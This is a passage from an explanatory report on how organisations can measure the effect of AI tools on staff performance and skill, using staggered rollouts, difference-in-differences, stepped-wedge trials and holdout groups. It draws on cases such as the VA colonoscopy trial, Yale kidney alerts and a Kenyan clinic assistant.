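People's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong and rose on the items it got right, so the average barely moved. The pattern was similar with Gemini, where accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items it got wrong. These drops matter far more than the average to anyone who employs people to catch an AI system's mistakes, because people add nothing when they repeat a correct answer.

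Shi and colleagues do not present these differences as effects of AI help. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Most of the instructions they checked did not say whether participants could search the web, and nobody knows who did. The people without AI may have been more careful or better informed for reasons unrelated to the tool.

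A stronger design records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, uses such records to calculate, for the cases where the AI is wrong,

change = share of final decisions that are correct − share of first decisions that are correct.

A negative figure means bad advice led people away from correct answers. Liu found such losses among people judging art and among professionals judging skin conditions. Liu also recommends reporting how people perform when the advice is right, since someone who ignored all advice would show no loss. The grants office could keep collecting first decisions after the launch, but those decisions would not replace a baseline recorded before exposure.

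Small errors in record-keeping can reverse the result of such a comparison. Shi and colleagues had some ratings from before they built their testing platform. These had no label for the kind of help people had received, so the software counted them as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted group then averaged 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 in the groups with AI.

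The extra answers made the unassisted group look better because a majority vote is more reliable when more people take part. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority answer is right 65% of the time with three people and 71% with seven. The error reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the researchers removed the old ratings.

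A second error had the opposite effect. One set of questions required four true-or-false answers, and the software accepted only one way of writing them. It discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working without AI, who typed freely, but only 0.08% of those from people working with Gemini, who used a screen that controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on those questions.

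The grants office can guard against both errors by using the same form with and without the tool, and by requiring an entry for the help each person had. It should treat a blank as "unknown", not "none". A trial run with a few dozen applications would show whether answers from either group were going missing, while the office could still fix the form.

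## How can a staggered rollout preserve a comparison?

Records from before the launch give the grants office U₀, the users' earlier score of 70, but not C, the score of people who worked through the following year without the tool. An office that plans to give everyone the tool can still measure C for a while by giving some people the tool later than others, which researchers call a staggered rollout. The people still waiting do the same work under the same rules, so their scores show roughly what would have happened without the tool.

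Many organisations stagger a rollout anyway, because they cannot train everybody in one week or afford enough licences at first. They then have to decide who goes first, and a lottery costs no more than any other method. If managers choose, they may start with their keenest or most capable teams. A lottery avoids that bias and is easier to defend to the people who have to wait. The ethical objection that delayed trials of fetal monitors is weaker when there are too few devices to go round.

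The lottery can set the order in which individuals, teams or whole sites get the tool. Colleagues in one room share tips and sometimes passwords, so ordering whole sites by lottery makes it less likely that people who are waiting will use the tool early. It also makes the comparison less precise, because people at the same site tend to get similar results.

### Difference-in-differences

A lottery among a few dozen sites rarely produces groups that start out exactly equal. Evaluators therefore often compare how much each group changed, not just where it ended up:

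effect = (users after − users before) − (waiting group after − waiting group before).

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1840s and calls it the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences. In the grants office, the users' score rose from 70 to 84. If the control group's score rose from 70 to 74, the effect is 14 − 4 = 10 points.

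The subtraction also removes any fixed gap between the groups. In the example where keen caseworkers volunteered for the tool, they scored 88 with it while their colleagues scored 70 without it. If the volunteers had scored 75 a year earlier and their colleagues 67, the volunteers gained 13 points and their colleagues 3. The 10-point difference between those gains is the tool's true effect, even though the volunteers already scored higher before they had the tool.

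This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption known as parallel trends. It may fail if the volunteers are keener and learn faster. If they had started at 72 and would have reached 78 by themselves, the calculation would give 16 − 3 = 13 points, overstating the tool's effect by 3. Evaluators can't check the assumption directly, because they can't observe how the users would have done without the tool. They can check whether the two groups' scores moved together in the months before the launch, which is a good reason to start recording scores early. Choosing the first users by lottery helps more, because faster learners would then be concentrated in one group only by chance.

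Baker and colleagues add two more conditions. The first is that people do not change their behaviour before they get the tool. A caseworker who hears in March that software will check budgets from June might stop learning the budget rules. The second is that giving the tool to one group does not affect the other group's results. If the early teams speed up and take over the hardest applications, the waiting teams' scores will rise because their work has become easier.

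### The Veterans Health Administration trial

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US veterans, ran a lottery of this kind for AI-assisted colonoscopy. In late 2022 it bought more than 100 detection devices. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, the VA did not have enough money to equip every medical centre, so it sent the devices to randomly selected ones. The VA's dashboard already reported adenoma detection rates for each site and endoscopist, so it did not need to set up a new measurement.

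In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared 42 sites that received devices between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. The control sites had no launch date, so the researchers assigned each one a random date to divide its colonoscopies into before and after periods.

| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change in points |
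|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 sites with devices | 106,993 | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 control sites | 227,207 | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |
| Difference | | −1.1 | +3.8 | +4.9 |

An equipped site that had only its own before-and-after figures would on average have credited the device with a gain of 4.2 points. Comparing the two groups after the launch gives 3.8. Difference-in-differences gives 4.9, because it adjusts for the equipped sites starting slightly behind and for detection at the other sites falling a little over the same months.

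The researchers also adjusted for differences between patients, endoscopists and sites, and reported an odds ratio of 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. At a detection rate of 50.7%, the odds are 0.507 / 0.493, or about 1.03. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 1.25, which corresponds to a detection rate of 55.6%, so the adjusted result is again a gain of about 4.9 points. The odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% and the likelihood by about a tenth, although GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes the result as a 22% higher likelihood.

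The control sites were especially useful for judging what happened to the weakest endoscopists. Of those who had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of colonoscopies before the launch, 55% reached 40% once they had a device. But 20% of the low scorers at control sites also reached 40% without one, so the 55% figure alone would overstate the devices' effect. Some of those who improved without a device had probably just had an unlucky few months before the launch.

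The choice of sites may not have been fully random. The registry entry and the published abstract both describe random selection, but according to online summaries of a talk by Dominitz (2025), the VA favoured sites with low detection rates. Both could be true if the VA chose at random but gave those sites a higher chance of selection. Favouring them would exaggerate the benefit if their low rates were partly bad luck, because those rates would have tended to rise anyway. But the equipped sites began only 1.1 points behind, so even if that whole gap was bad luck and later disappeared, a gain of 3.8 points would remain.

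### Why the trial could not measure deskilling

Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on cancer outcomes and any deskilling of endoscopists are still unknown. Their trial measured the effect of having a device available, and they had no record of which colonoscopies it was switched on for. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies.

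The trial's data are therefore consistent with very different effects on skill, since each could produce the same overall gain of about 4.9 points. If endoscopists used the device in exactly 80% of colonoscopies and did as well as ever in the other 20%, the device must have added about 6.1 points when it was on, since 0.8 × 6.1 ≈ 4.9. If their unassisted detection rate had instead fallen by 6 points, as in the Polish study, the device must have added about 7.6 points when it was on, since 0.8 × 7.6 − 0.2 × 6 ≈ 4.9.

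A staggered rollout can separate them if it is designed to. While the control sites were still waiting for devices, the VA could have switched off those at the equipped sites in randomly chosen weeks. Detection in those weeks would have given U₁, detection at the control sites gave C, and the difference would have shown whether the endoscopists had lost skill or dropped useful habits.

The question matters most for trainees. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial on the trial, which warned that trainees might come to depend on the device and that it might hide their lack of skill until somebody removed it.

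### A rollout that managers scheduled

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a rollout that did not assign access by lottery. A large American business-software company gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The tool ran on GPT-3, which is now very old, so the size of the gain the study found is weak evidence about current tools.

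Two employees of the supplier led all the training sessions alongside their other work, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of users. Managers decided which agents would attend and when, and tried to avoid sending a whole team at once. In an average team, the share of agents with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the tool.

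Agents who got the AI tool were already resolving 2.0 customer problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. With the tool, they resolved 2.5. Comparing users with non-users would therefore give a gain of 0.8 an hour, or 47%, and comparing users with their own earlier results would give 0.5, or 25%. But agents also improve with experience. After the researchers accounted for each agent's usual level, the month and the agent's time in the job, the gain was 0.30 an hour, or 15%.

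That method accounts for managers picking strong agents, but not for managers picking agents they expected to improve, which would break the parallel trends assumption. The researchers repeated the analysis using the date when the tool first reached an agent's company, office and team, which doesn't depend on when a manager chose that agent. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 an hour. This is some reassurance that favouritism did not create the result, although teams that started early could also have differed from the others.

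The company had run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, with about 50 agents. With a list of the roughly 25 agents in the control group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could have used the randomisation for a cleaner check. They had no information on who was in that group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other agents who did not have the tool, and found similar gains.

### Giving everyone the tool in turn

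An organisation that has promised the tool to everyone can use a lottery to decide when each group gets it. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the tool, and groups switch to it at set intervals in a random order until all of them have it. One way to analyse such trials is with models that let the treatment's effect change over time. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) applies them to PONDER, a trial of prompts in patients' electronic records that were meant to influence doctors' decisions.

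In the invented example below, three teams of caseworkers get a tool one quarter apart. Without it, every team would score 70 throughout. The tool adds 2 points in a team's first quarter of use, 8 in its second and 14 in its third, because staff get better at using it.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 70 | 72 (tool) | 78 (tool) | 84 (tool) |
| Team 2 | 70 | 70 | 72 (tool) | 78 (tool) |
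| Team 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 72 (tool) |

In the third quarter, team 3 is still waiting. Comparing teams 1 and 2 with team 3 gives the correct figures of 8 points for team 1, which is in its second quarter of use, and 2 points for team 2, which is in its first.

The standard way to combine all twelve scores is a regression that allows each team and each quarter its own level, and estimates a single effect, β, of having the tool:

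score = team level + quarter level + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without it) + error.

For the scores in the table, β is −1, so an evaluator relying on this regression would report that the tool lowers scores by one point. The tool actually raised scores every time a team used it, by 6 points on average.

### Why early adopters make poor controls

The regression goes wrong because it uses teams that already have the tool as controls for teams that are just getting it. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups over two periods. Many of those comparisons are sound, such as team 1 against a team that is still waiting. But when team 3 gets the tool in the fourth quarter, its score rises by 2 points, while team 1's rises by 6 because its staff are still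 improving. Using team 1 as the control treats those 6 points as the gain team 3 would have made without the tool, so the tool's effect appears to be 2 − 6 = −4 points.

For three teams on this schedule, the estimate works out as

β = 1.2 × (effect in first quarter of use) + 0.1 × (effect in second) − 0.3 × (effect in third).

Here that is 2.4 + 0.8 − 4.2 = −1. The effect in the third quarter of use has a negative weight, so the more the tool helps experienced users, the lower the estimate. The weights add up to 1, so the regression would give the right answer if the tool had the same effect in every quarter.

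The problem also appears in real data. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) examines state minimum wage increases in the US. About 20% of the weight in the standard estimate came from comparisons that used states with an earlier increase as controls. Those comparisons gave an average effect of −0.006, while comparisons with states that had no increase gave +0.006. The standard estimate mixes the two sets, though the gap between them doesn't measure bias alone because they cover different states and lengths of time.

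Evaluators can avoid the problem by using only groups still waiting for the tool as controls. One such method, imputation, estimates team and quarter levels from scores recorded without the tool. It uses those levels to predict what each team would have scored without the tool, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses imputation to study open-source software projects that adopted Cursor at different dates. The projects chose their own dates, so the researchers also matched adopters with similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several of the newer methods and got results close to their original 15%. That makes sense because the gain in their study appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level.

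*Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers used to analyse stepped-wedge trials with regressions much like the one above, assuming that a treatment worked at once and that its effect then stayed constant. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends allowing the effect to vary with time since treatment started, unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate.

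Even that may not be enough for AI tools. Their effect can change as staff gain practice, which depends on when each team started. It can also change when the supplier updates the model, usually on the same date for every team. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that if an analysis allows for one kind of change when the other is occurring, its estimate can have the wrong sign. The office should therefore record which version of the model is in use each month and, if possible, keep it fixed until the last team has the tool.

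### Keeping the waiting group separate

Some people leave the site where the lottery put them. *A Crisis in Scope*, an article about recruitment at the VA, reports that 8.2% of the VA's gastroenterologists retired or left for other employers in 2021. Departures at that rate would do little harm over a six-month trial, but they could change the staff at each site considerably over several years. If an experienced user of the tool transfers to a waiting site, that site's scores no longer show how people do without exposure to it. The organisers of EMBED, a trial in 21 American emergency departments, planned for a similar problem. They paired some departments, in some cases because many doctors worked at both, and gave each pair the same treatment, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Pragmatic Trials Experienced Significant Impacts of COVID-19 on Trial Activities* (2022).

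Waiting groups may also get AI elsewhere. Endoscopists cannot bring in their own detection devices, but a hospital can buy one, and the VA study excludes sites that acquired devices outside the lottery, according to its registry entry. This keeps AI out of the control group but can weaken the randomisation. If keen control sites bought devices and were excluded while equally keen equipped sites stayed in, the remaining groups would differ in keenness. Contamination is harder to prevent in an office, where anyone waiting for the official tool can open a chatbot on a phone. Asking waiting staff each month what they used would at least show what the tool was being compared with.

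If managers want their eager teams to go first, the office can partly accommodate them by asking for volunteers and drawing lots among those teams only. Teams that lose the draw wait a few months. This gives a fair estimate of what the tool does for eager teams, though reluctant ones might gain less. Letting managers swap teams after the draw is much more damaging, because it brings back the bias that the lottery removed.

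The comparison ends when the last group gets the tool. In the invented example, every team has the tool by the fourth quarter, so the office has no sound way to measure the 14-point effect in team 1's third quarter of use. The schedule has to leave some group waiting for as long as the effect takes to appear, which could be a few weeks for speed but years for a loss of skill. Otherwise, the office must keep some people without the tool after the rollout.

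The VA's comparison ended because the trial succeeded. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA had used the trial's results and the survey in deciding to buy devices for all of its facilities. According to summaries of the 2025 talk, detection had fallen slightly in the second six months, possibly because endoscopists were using the devices less. The summaries also say that the VA distributed 385 devices to 153 facilities and, as Dominitz described, now tracks their use in the software that endoscopists use to document procedures. Unlike the trial's data, those records could show which colonoscopies endoscopists do without AI, but no waiting sites remain for comparison.

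## When is it worth keeping a group without the tool?

An organisation that wants to keep measuring a tool's effect after a staggered rollout ends needs a holdout group, meaning people, sites or cases that it deliberately keeps without the tool after general use begins. If the tool helps, someone goes without that help for as long as the holdout lasts.

### What to hold back

The grants office could withhold the tool from some people, at some sites, for some cases or during some periods, and it could keep the same people without it permanently or rotate them.

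| What the office does | Who works without the tool | What their scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives the tool to ten caseworkers | The same ten, always | C |
| Never gives it to one branch | Everyone at that branch, always | C, with less chance of borrowing the tool |
| Hides it on a random tenth of applications | Everyone, on some cases | U₁ |
| Switches it off in random weeks | Everyone, some of the time | U₁ |
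| Takes it from a different ten people each quarter | Each person in turn | U₁, perhaps rising over the quarter |

Only the permanent groups show how people perform if they have never used the tool. In the invented figures, they score 74. That score also stays up to date as the rules and applications change, unlike the 70 the office recorded before the launch. The other designs measure how people who are used to the tool perform without it, so they would give a gap of 18 points instead of the tool's true effect of 10.

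If an office withholds the tool from some applications, each caseworker decides some with it and some without, so differences in ability between caseworkers cancel out. Even a small office handles hundreds of applications, so there are many decisions to compare.

Rotation keeps people in practice, as the safety alert encouraging airline pilots to fly by hand was meant to do. It can also show whether a loss is temporary. If caseworkers score 66 in their first week without the tool and 73 in their tenth, they had probably lost a habit they could regain. But rotation exposes everyone to the tool, so an office that also wants to know C needs a permanent group that stays out of the rotation and never uses the tool.

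### Prediction tools that spoil their own data

Some tools also need a holdout because their predictions change what happens, which researchers call performative prediction. When a tool predicts a bad outcome and people act to prevent it, the records no longer show what would have happened without the prediction.

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) uses pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, to illustrate the problem. A score called ASPRE estimates a woman's risk early in pregnancy, and doctors can give aspirin to those at high risk. In a deliberately exaggerated example, 60% of women with certain characteristics would develop pre-eclampsia under ordinary care. The score flags them, doctors give nearly all of them aspirin, and the rate drops to 2%.

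Anyone who checks the score against those records will find that it predicted a 60% risk for women of whom only 2% fell ill, and may think it badly wrong. Retraining it on the same records is worse, because the new score puts these women's risk at 2%, so doctors stop treating them and 70% develop the condition. That is more than the original 60% because the 60% reflected ordinary care, in which doctors would have given some of them aspirin anyway.

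In practice, the damage depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once.

Retraining only on women whom the score flagged but doctors did not treat would not solve the problem, because doctors usually have reasons for not treating someone, and those reasons may not be in the records. Statisticians could instead try to model the effect of each treatment, but Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that most British healthcare settings do not record treatments in enough detail. With a random holdout, doctors never see some patients'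 scores, so those patients' outcomes show the risk under ordinary care.

### How many people to leave out

A larger holdout gives a more accurate new score, but more people go without a score in the meantime. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Suppose there are N pregnancies and n of them are in the holdout. Let k₁ be the risk of pre-eclampsia for a woman in the holdout, and k₂(n) the risk for a woman whose doctor uses a score trained on n held-out women. The expected number of cases is

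L(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Moving one more woman into the holdout costs her the benefit of the score, k₁ − k₂(n). It also makes the score slightly better for the other N − n women. The best size is where the loss equals the gain:

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n) × (N − n).

Here k₂′(n) is the slope of k₂, which is negative because risk falls as the score improves.

In a worked example published with their software, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *ASPRE example*, consider a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the tenth of women who seem to be at highest risk, and that it cuts those women's risk by 63%. Without the score, k₁ is about 2.35%. They did not have the original patient data, so they simulated it and estimated

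k₂(n) = 0.347 × n^(−0.889) + 0.02025.

The second term is the risk that would remain with unlimited training data, and the first is the penalty for having only n women to learn from. Putting different sizes into the formula gives these results:

| Women held out | Risk for women with the new score | Expected cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.100% | 8,404 |
| 5,000 | 2.043% | 8,189 |
| 10,271 (the best size) | 2.035% | 8,172 |
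| 20,000 | 2.031% | 8,187 |
| 50,000 | 2.028% | 8,274 |

At the best size, the women in the holdout have about 33 more cases than they would with the score, but the region has about 230 fewer cases overall than it would with a holdout of 1,000. Other estimates in the paper put the best size nearer 13,000, but the exact size matters little, since any holdout between 5,000 and 20,000 comes within about 17 cases of the minimum.

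A simpler version shows how the best size depends on the population. Suppose each woman in the holdout loses a benefit k, and the penalty for limited data is c/n. The cost is then kn + (c/n)(N − n), which is lowest at

n = √(cN/k).

A region with four times as many pregnancies therefore needs a holdout only twice as large, which is half as large a share of its patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend holding women out late in the five years, so that the new score is based on recent data.

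### When the aim is to measure human judgement

The grants office can't use this formula to decide how many caseworkers to hold out. The region needs enough patients to retrain a score, and it can reach that number in a short period. The office is measuring unassisted judgement, so it needs enough different caseworkers, and they must go without the tool long enough for any change to appear in the skills of those who use it.

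Leakage is also a bigger problem when the holdout is meant to measure judgement than when it is used to update the score. Doctors may learn from the score which women are at risk and apply that knowledge to women in the holdout, which changes the judgement being measured. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem for updating the score, because a change that lasts becomes part of the ordinary care that the next score should reflect.

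For the office, precision depends mainly on the smaller group. If h caseworkers are in the holdout, u use the tool, and s is the standard deviation of individual caseworkers' scores, the 95% margin of error for the tool's effect is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/h + 1/u).

Suppose s is 10 points. With 20 caseworkers in each group, the margin is about 6 points either way. With 5 in the holdout and 35 using the tool, it is about 9, so if the true effect is 10 points, the estimate could fall anywhere from 1 to 19. A department with 4,000 caseworkers could hold out 100 of them, or 2.5%, and get a margin of 2 points. A small office would do better to share a holdout with several others than to hold out a few of its own staff.

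The benefit also differs from that of a holdout of patients, which leads to a better score. A holdout of caseworkers is worth keeping only if its result could change what the office does, such as whether it renews the licence or retrains its staff.

### Kidney alerts at Yale

The best-documented examples are randomised trials that withheld a tool from some people or cases from the start and ended within a few years. In Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system introduced a pop-up that told doctors when a patient's kidney function had dropped suddenly. The pop-up used a simple rule based on blood tests, not machine learning. From March 2018 to December 2019, the software randomly assigned each of 6,030 patients either to a group whose doctors saw the alert or to a control group, for whom it logged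 the alert without showing it.

Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The researchers found no explanation, and a difference in a small subgroup can arise by chance. However, the death rate at those hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the control group's rate was not unusually low.

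Hospitals without a holdout group might well have thought such alerts worked. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts, but no fall in deaths.

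### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld a risk-scoring tool from a random half of first court hearings for two and a half years. At these hearings, a court official decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released before trial. The tool estimates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends whether to require a deposit.

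In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations when they could see them. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when officials saw the score, compared with 58% when they did not. Outcomes did not change. About 28% of people in the group with scores had new criminal activity recorded, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail deterred few people. In *Man and Machine*, a review of such tools, Dyevre (2026) likewise finds at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far.

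Courts also face a version of the spoiled-data problem. If an official demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it, so the needless demands can't be counted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that withholding the score at random still allows a comparison. Suppose officials see the score for one group of 1,000 people but not for another. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each, say M, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If officials correctly release 600 of them with the score and 580 without it, the needless demands number M − 600 and M − 580. Showing officials the score therefore prevented 20 needless demands, whatever M is. The method requires that arrested people do not learn whether the official saw a score, since knowing could change how they behave.

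Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to interim data on 943 hearings without the score and 948 with it. Decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the hearings where officials had not seen it and 76% where they had, but the share of wrong decisions did not change. As in the Swedish mammography trial, the same people worked with and without the tool, so the comparison could not show whether using the tool had changed their unaided judgement.

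The county stopped withholding scores before it knew the trial's result. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible people in custody would get a score starting in January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, came four years later.

### A clinic assistant in Kenya

In Kenya, researchers withheld an AI assistant from some clinicians rather than for some cases. The assistant, AI Consult, ran on the now outdated GPT-4o and checks clinicians' notes for possible mistakes, warning them when it finds any. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use a record system with the assistant enabled and 51 to use the same system with it disabled. The two groups together saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April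 and July 2025.

ReachMD reports that treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the AI did make better decisions and keep better notes. The trial was too short to show much about lasting changes in skill, and some clinicians in the control group may have used the assistant before, because an earlier study took place at the same chain of clinics.

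Software companies run much longer holdouts on their customers, commonly keeping new features from a small random share of users for months to see whether gains from short experiments last. A user who sees an older page layout rarely suffers, and Chislett and colleagues make the same point about holdouts on a social media platform that predicts clicks on advertisements. But these holdouts measure what customers do, not how well staff work unaided, and engineers have to keep the old version running.

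### Withholding a tool that may help

The obvious objection to a holdout is that someone may be harmed because the tool was off. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi says AI Consult helped her catch a child's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the earlier study of AI Consult, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and all those surveyed thought it improved their care.

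Yet the later trial found no measurable benefit to patients, and at two of the Yale hospitals the patients without the tool seem to have been safer. When a holdout starts, nobody usually knows which group is better off. Treatment failures were rare in the Kenyan trial, so its result does not prove that the assistant is useless. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic could therefore have good evidence of fewer errors long before it has any evidence about patients' health, and it should decide in advance which kind of evidence would end the holdout.

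Once a tool has been shown to help, uncertainty no longer justifies withholding it. Chislett and colleagues observe that if a score improves care, the group without it is worse off, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it. They still defend some holdouts (groups kept without the score) because without one the score gradually becomes less accurate for everybody. That argument supports a holdout used for retraining, but not one kept only out of curiosity about human skill.

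The severity of the possible harm matters more than the size of the average benefit. Chislett and colleagues compare a Scottish score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year with an American model that checks for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes. A family doctor without the Scottish score still has time to notice a patient getting worse, but a patient with sepsis may die before anyone notices. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout for the sepsis model unacceptable even with consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the same limit by making k₁ infinite, so that no gain for other patients can justify leaving one person without the tool.

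### Consent and stopping rules

Asking patients for consent respects their choice, but those who agree to go without a tool may differ from the rest, and a score trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Randomly choosing whole hospitals avoids that bias and gives patients in the same hospital the same care. It also makes care depend on where someone lives and gives patients no say. Chislett and colleagues think holdouts without consent can be defensible where the harm is small and not immediate, but warn that they could damage trust in the health service.

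An ethics board at Yale waived consent because seeking it would have meant telling patients in the control group about their kidney injury, which they would then have told their doctors, and because the board considered an alert to carry minimal risk. The deaths cast doubt on the board's view of the risk. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, writes in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) that a hospital may be free to switch on an alert with no real oversight, yet be unable to study it rigorously.

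The trial had an outside safety board and rules for stopping early, which required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. But its formal interim analysis pooled the hospitals then in the trial, before the two non-teaching ones had joined. Coons, writing for Relias Media, reports that Wilson planned a separate safety check at non-teaching hospitals in later research. A holdout needs separate safety checks for each important group, covering harm from using the tool and from going without it.

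### Fairness to staff and legal risk

In an office, much of the burden falls on the staff. If the grants office pays bonuses for the number of applications checked, caseworkers assigned by lottery to the holdout lose money. The office can set separate targets for them or base their bonus on the average for all staff, and it should keep the comparison out of appraisals. Rotation shares the burden more evenly but leaves no permanently unexposed group. Paying a few people extra to stay unexposed for a fixed time may be the better compromise. Some will still object to working without AI, as many of METR's developers did.

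The legal risk of keeping a group without the tool varies by country and profession, but it tends to grow over time. Courts often judge professionals by what competent colleagues do, so a doctor who works without a new tool becomes harder to defend once most hospitals have it. Obstetricians feared this with fetal monitors. If a hospital stores the tool's output but hides it from doctors, a patient's lawyer could also find a correct warning that nobody read. Before withholding the tool, the hospital should decide who may see that output and when, obtain ethical and legal approval, and record why the tool's benefit is uncertain. Choosing the group by lottery also helps protect an employer against a claim of discrimination.

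### Leakage and shrinking holdouts

Even an acceptable holdout can become a biased comparison if people apply what they learn from the tool to cases without it. Wilson and colleagues expected doctors to learn from the alerts and recognise kidney injury sooner in patients without alerts. They could not easily assign doctors instead of patients, because a typical patient's record reached seven different clinicians. They increased the sample by 20% to compensate, which makes a smaller effect easier to detect but does not remove the bias. They found no sign that the alerts' effect faded as doctors gained experience with them.

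Where each client has only one caseworker or doctor, an organisation can prevent much of this by having separate staff handle the held-out cases. In the grants office, caseworkers in the holdout should not review applications that colleagues have already checked with the tool, or attend training based on its warnings.

A permanent holdout also shrinks. If 10% of its members leave each year, a group of 20 has about 12 left after five years. The office cannot simply replace those who leave, because new recruits may have used similar tools in their last job or at university. Those who stay may not be typical of the staff, for instance because they dislike AI or are close to retirement. Starting with a larger group would leave more people after five years, but it would not remove this bias.

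Moving people out of the holdout early also biases the comparison. If managers give the tool to struggling members, the average score of those who remain rises, and the tool appears to help less than it does. The office should record every departure and transfer, compare the leavers' earlier scores with those of the remaining members, and set an end date early enough that the holdout is still large enough for a reliable comparison.

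## Can work archived before AI stand in for a baseline?

An organisation that has no holdout group and never tested its staff before the launch may still have their old work on file. If it can score that work and today's work by the same standard, it can estimate U₀, how well staff did before they had the tool. It cannot use the old work to estimate C, because that work comes from an earlier time and the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison remain.

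### What the archive has to contain

Suppose the grants office still has 500 decisions from the year before it bought its tool. To judge them, a grader needs each application in full as the caseworker received it, the rules in force at the time, and the decision with the reasons for it. The grader should also know the working conditions, such as the time limit, the software available and whether a colleague checked the result. The office needs a record of each caseworker's experience, or it could mistake the effect of hiring many new caseworkers for an effect of the tool. It also helps to know outcomes, such as whether an auditor later found a fault.

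The office also needs proof of each file's date. The date on a computer file is weak evidence, because copying or re-saving the file can change it. The office can get stronger evidence by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and registering it with an independent timestamping service. If the file later produces the same code, nobody has altered it since. The date still doesn't prove that the caseworker worked without AI, so the office has to record which tools its staff could use.

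Finally, the archive should hold all the past work or a random sample of it. Offices often keep their best reports as models for new staff, and an archive of only those would make past work look better than it was.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Few archives meet these conditions as well as the records of Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. The board position is the whole task, and the next move is the finished work. The date when AI arrived is also fairly clear, because AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other very strong programs followed in 2017.

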